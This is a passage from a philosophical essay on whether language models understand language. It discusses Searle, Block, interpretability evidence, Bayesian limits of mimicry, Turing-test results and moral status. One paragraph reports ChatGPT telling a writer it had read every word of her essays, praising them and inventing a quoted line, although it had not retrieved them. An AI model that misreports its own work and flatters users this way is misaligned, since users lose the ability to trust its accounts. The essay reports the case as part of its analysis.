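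Of the three thought experiments, only the octopus gives a reason to prefer one kind of training to another, so it's the most useful to Li. But it is an argument about the data a system learns from. Bender and Koller would have much less to object to if a system learned to copy conversations from video that showed the speakers' surroundings and gestures, and that system would still be imitating people. Searle's argument applies to any program and Block's to a way of producing replies, so none of the three is an objection to imitation itself.

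### Current positions on language models

Some philosophers think that chatbots don't understand language and that their output doesn't mean anything. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, trace the second claim to Grice and others who base meaning on intentions. If meaningful speech requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions, then a chatbot's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means nothing and so isn't true.

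Stone and Stojnić reject that conclusion without claiming that chatbots have minds. They hold that social conventions give words their ordinary meaning, and that people's words, too, can differ from what they have in mind. A chatbot's "good luck" therefore has its usual meaning, whether or not the system wished anyone luck. This seems right, even for sentences that aren't true. People who complain that a chatbot has flattered them or invented a quotation are taking its words at their ordinary meaning.

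Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, intentions and understanding in the full sense. They start from what the systems appear to do, such as answering questions, and rely on ordinary connections between mental abilities: someone who answers a question correctly normally knows the answer, and someone who knows something believes it. The weak point is that these connections normally hold among people, who learned to answer questions by finding things out, but Block's machine, which uses a list, answers questions too. Cappelen and Dever would need a further reason to treat a language model as more like a person than like that machine.

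Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for that reason inside the models. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and divide it into three kinds:

- *Conceptual understanding* is having one internal representation for the many ways in which the same thing can appear.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* is connecting these representations into facts and keeping track as the facts change.
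- *Principled understanding* is grasping a rule that unifies many facts, instead of storing them separately.

In the exam example, a model would have the first kind if "finals", "a test" and the equivalent words in other languages activated the same representation. It would have the second if it connected that representation with this student and with tomorrow, and updated the connection when someone told it the exam had moved. It would have the third if it had learned a general rule about how morning commitments limit what people do the night before.

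Anthropic researchers' main example of a concept is a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's 2024 model. The pattern became active when a text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model was given pictures of it. To test whether the model used this pattern, the researchers fixed its activity at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge, so the pattern affected the model's answer and didn't merely accompany the topic.

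As evidence for principled understanding, they cite grokking. A network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later, it quite suddenly begins to get the new ones right, and measures of its internal complexity usually fall at the same time. In effect, it has gone from storing answers, like a small version of Block's machine, to using a rule, even though the training objective hasn't changed.

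Beckmann and Queloz find that language models use memorized fragments and shallow cues alongside more general mechanisms, so the same model might understand one remark and merely match a pattern in the next. This fits the uneven test results better than a simple yes or no about whether models understand. We can therefore learn little about a model as a whole from one impressive or silly answer.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that there are good reasons to doubt whether these models' apparent understanding is genuine, and points out that "understanding" has no agreed definition. It discusses one proposal, by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, that treats understanding as causal knowledge about concepts. By that standard, a system that knows exams and absences go together would also have to know which one leads to the other.

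The sceptics' case is strongest on whether a chatbot takes part in a conversation. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) cites the philosopher O'Connor's conclusion that behaviour alone can't settle whether language models are fellow participants in our use of language. The evidence from inside the models bears mainly on whether they grasp what people mean. It makes it hard to deny outright that they do, but it gives much less support to Cappelen and Dever's claims about belief and intention.

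### Sounding human

A fitting reply is good evidence of understanding only if a system without understanding would be unlikely to give it. Suppose that 80 per cent of systems that grasp why the student isn't coming would wish her luck. Among systems that grasp nothing and have never trained on human conversation, perhaps 1 per cent would produce the same words by accident. If the two kinds of system were equally common to begin with, a reply of "good luck" would raise the probability of understanding from 50 per cent to

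0.8 / (0.8 + 0.01) ≈ 99 per cent

Developers train chatbots to produce the replies that people give. If a chatbot is as likely to understand as not, and 80 per cent of those that understand say "good luck", but so do 70 per cent of those that don't, then the reply raises the probability of understanding only from 50 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 53 per cent. Training has removed nearly all of the reply's value as evidence. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews have raised this problem about feelings. A system trained on human writing can reproduce the behaviour that people treat as a sign of feeling, whether or not it feels anything.

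This problem especially affects the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine could show intelligence by passing for a person in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 people play 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The participants were undergraduates in San Diego and workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The table shows the percentage of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the person.

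| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without | 17 | 25 | 21 |

The persona instructed GPT-4.5 to write as a rather introverted nineteen-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves off full stops and usually answers in fewer than five words. These instructions doubled the model's success rate. They almost certainly didn't double how well it understood the interrogators, so much of the difference must come from style. Even ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, partly because some interrogators thought no AI would be so rude.

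The interrogators weren't looking for understanding in most games. They made small talk in 61 per cent of them and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. A witness's *lack* of knowledge was one of the best clues to whether it was a human or a machine. Jones and Bergen therefore call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence. They also argue that tricks of style can't fully explain the results, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person to win. That is fair, since a witness who replied with nonsense would have lost. But half the games had no more than eight messages, and a system can most easily get by without grasping anyone's reasons in short, casual exchanges.

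Results also depend on who is judging and how the test works. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a version in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a machine. They identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent when it was a machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has passed a Turing test in Finnish, but that other versions of the test have given different results.

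What a chatbot writes about itself is even less reliable. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She gave it links, and it called the first piece "stunning". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading every word and that a line about Madonna had stuck with it. She had written no such line, and the system hadn't retrieved the texts. Editors who have read an essay often mention a line that stuck with them, so the reply was a good imitation of an editor. Guinzburg could check it against her own essays, but there is nothing comparable to check when a chatbot writes that it is pleased for someone.

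### Evidence less open to mimicry

Mimicry is a bigger problem for some senses of understanding than for others. Block points out that an actor can pretend perfectly to be in pain without being in pain, but that it's much harder to see how someone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being so. To find a case, he had to invent an impossibly large list. Grasping reasons is also hard to fake because, on Hills's account, it is largely a matter of what one can do. A system that could explain any remark, and work out what would follow if the circumstances were different, would have most of the relevant abilities, not just appear to have them.

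Testers need questions that a system can't answer by giving the usual human reply. They could describe a village where students prepare for exams by dancing late into the night, and ask what a student there means if she answers an invitation to a dance with "I have an exam tomorrow." She is probably coming, but a system that relied on the usual connection between exams and refusals would think she was declining, and the correct answer isn't in any transcript. A system could get one such question right by luck, but it would be hard to explain correct answers about many invented customs as imitation. Similarly, Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something strange or used known tricks for making a chatbot ignore its instructions.

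Experiments that change a model's activations are also less exposed to the problem of mimicry, because training on human text doesn't reward a network for having activations that look like understanding to a researcher. They have other problems, as the disagreements about probes showed. The best evidence would be a system that handles the dancing village correctly and whose answer changes in the expected way when researchers alter its representation of what the student intends.

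We can also look at what a system does after the conversation. If an assistant that organizes parties learns that the student has an exam, it should order one meal fewer and not ask her to bring the music. If it then learns that the exam has moved, it should change these plans without anyone telling it to. Behaving this way consistently would support the claim that the assistant has something like a belief about her, though it would not show that the assistant feels anything.

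Researchers who study animals have long had to decide what they can infer about minds from behaviour, and *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) proposes that people who study AI learn from them. Searle observes that we attribute mental states to dogs partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours. But a language model doesn't share our biology, and we can explain what it says about pain by its training on written descriptions of pain, which a dog never learned from.

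### Consciousness and moral status

If a system grasps why people say things, it doesn't follow that it is conscious or that it matters morally how we treat it. Grasping the student's reasons means being able to connect her words with her situation and aims, while being conscious means having experience. Searle thinks that no program by itself could produce a mind. Many of his critics think the right organization would be enough, but they would still have to say which organization, and the one that lets a system interpret excuses about exams may not be the one that produces the experience of pain.

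Moral status usually depends on whether a being can suffer or has interests that others can harm. A newborn baby can't understand why anyone says anything, yet how we treat her matters very much, so a lack of understanding doesn't show that a being lacks moral status. Conversely, a system might explain a grieving customer's request perfectly and have no experiences that could go well or badly for it. To find out whether it has such experiences, researchers would need evidence about its feelings and interests, and its human-sounding words are least reliable as evidence about those.
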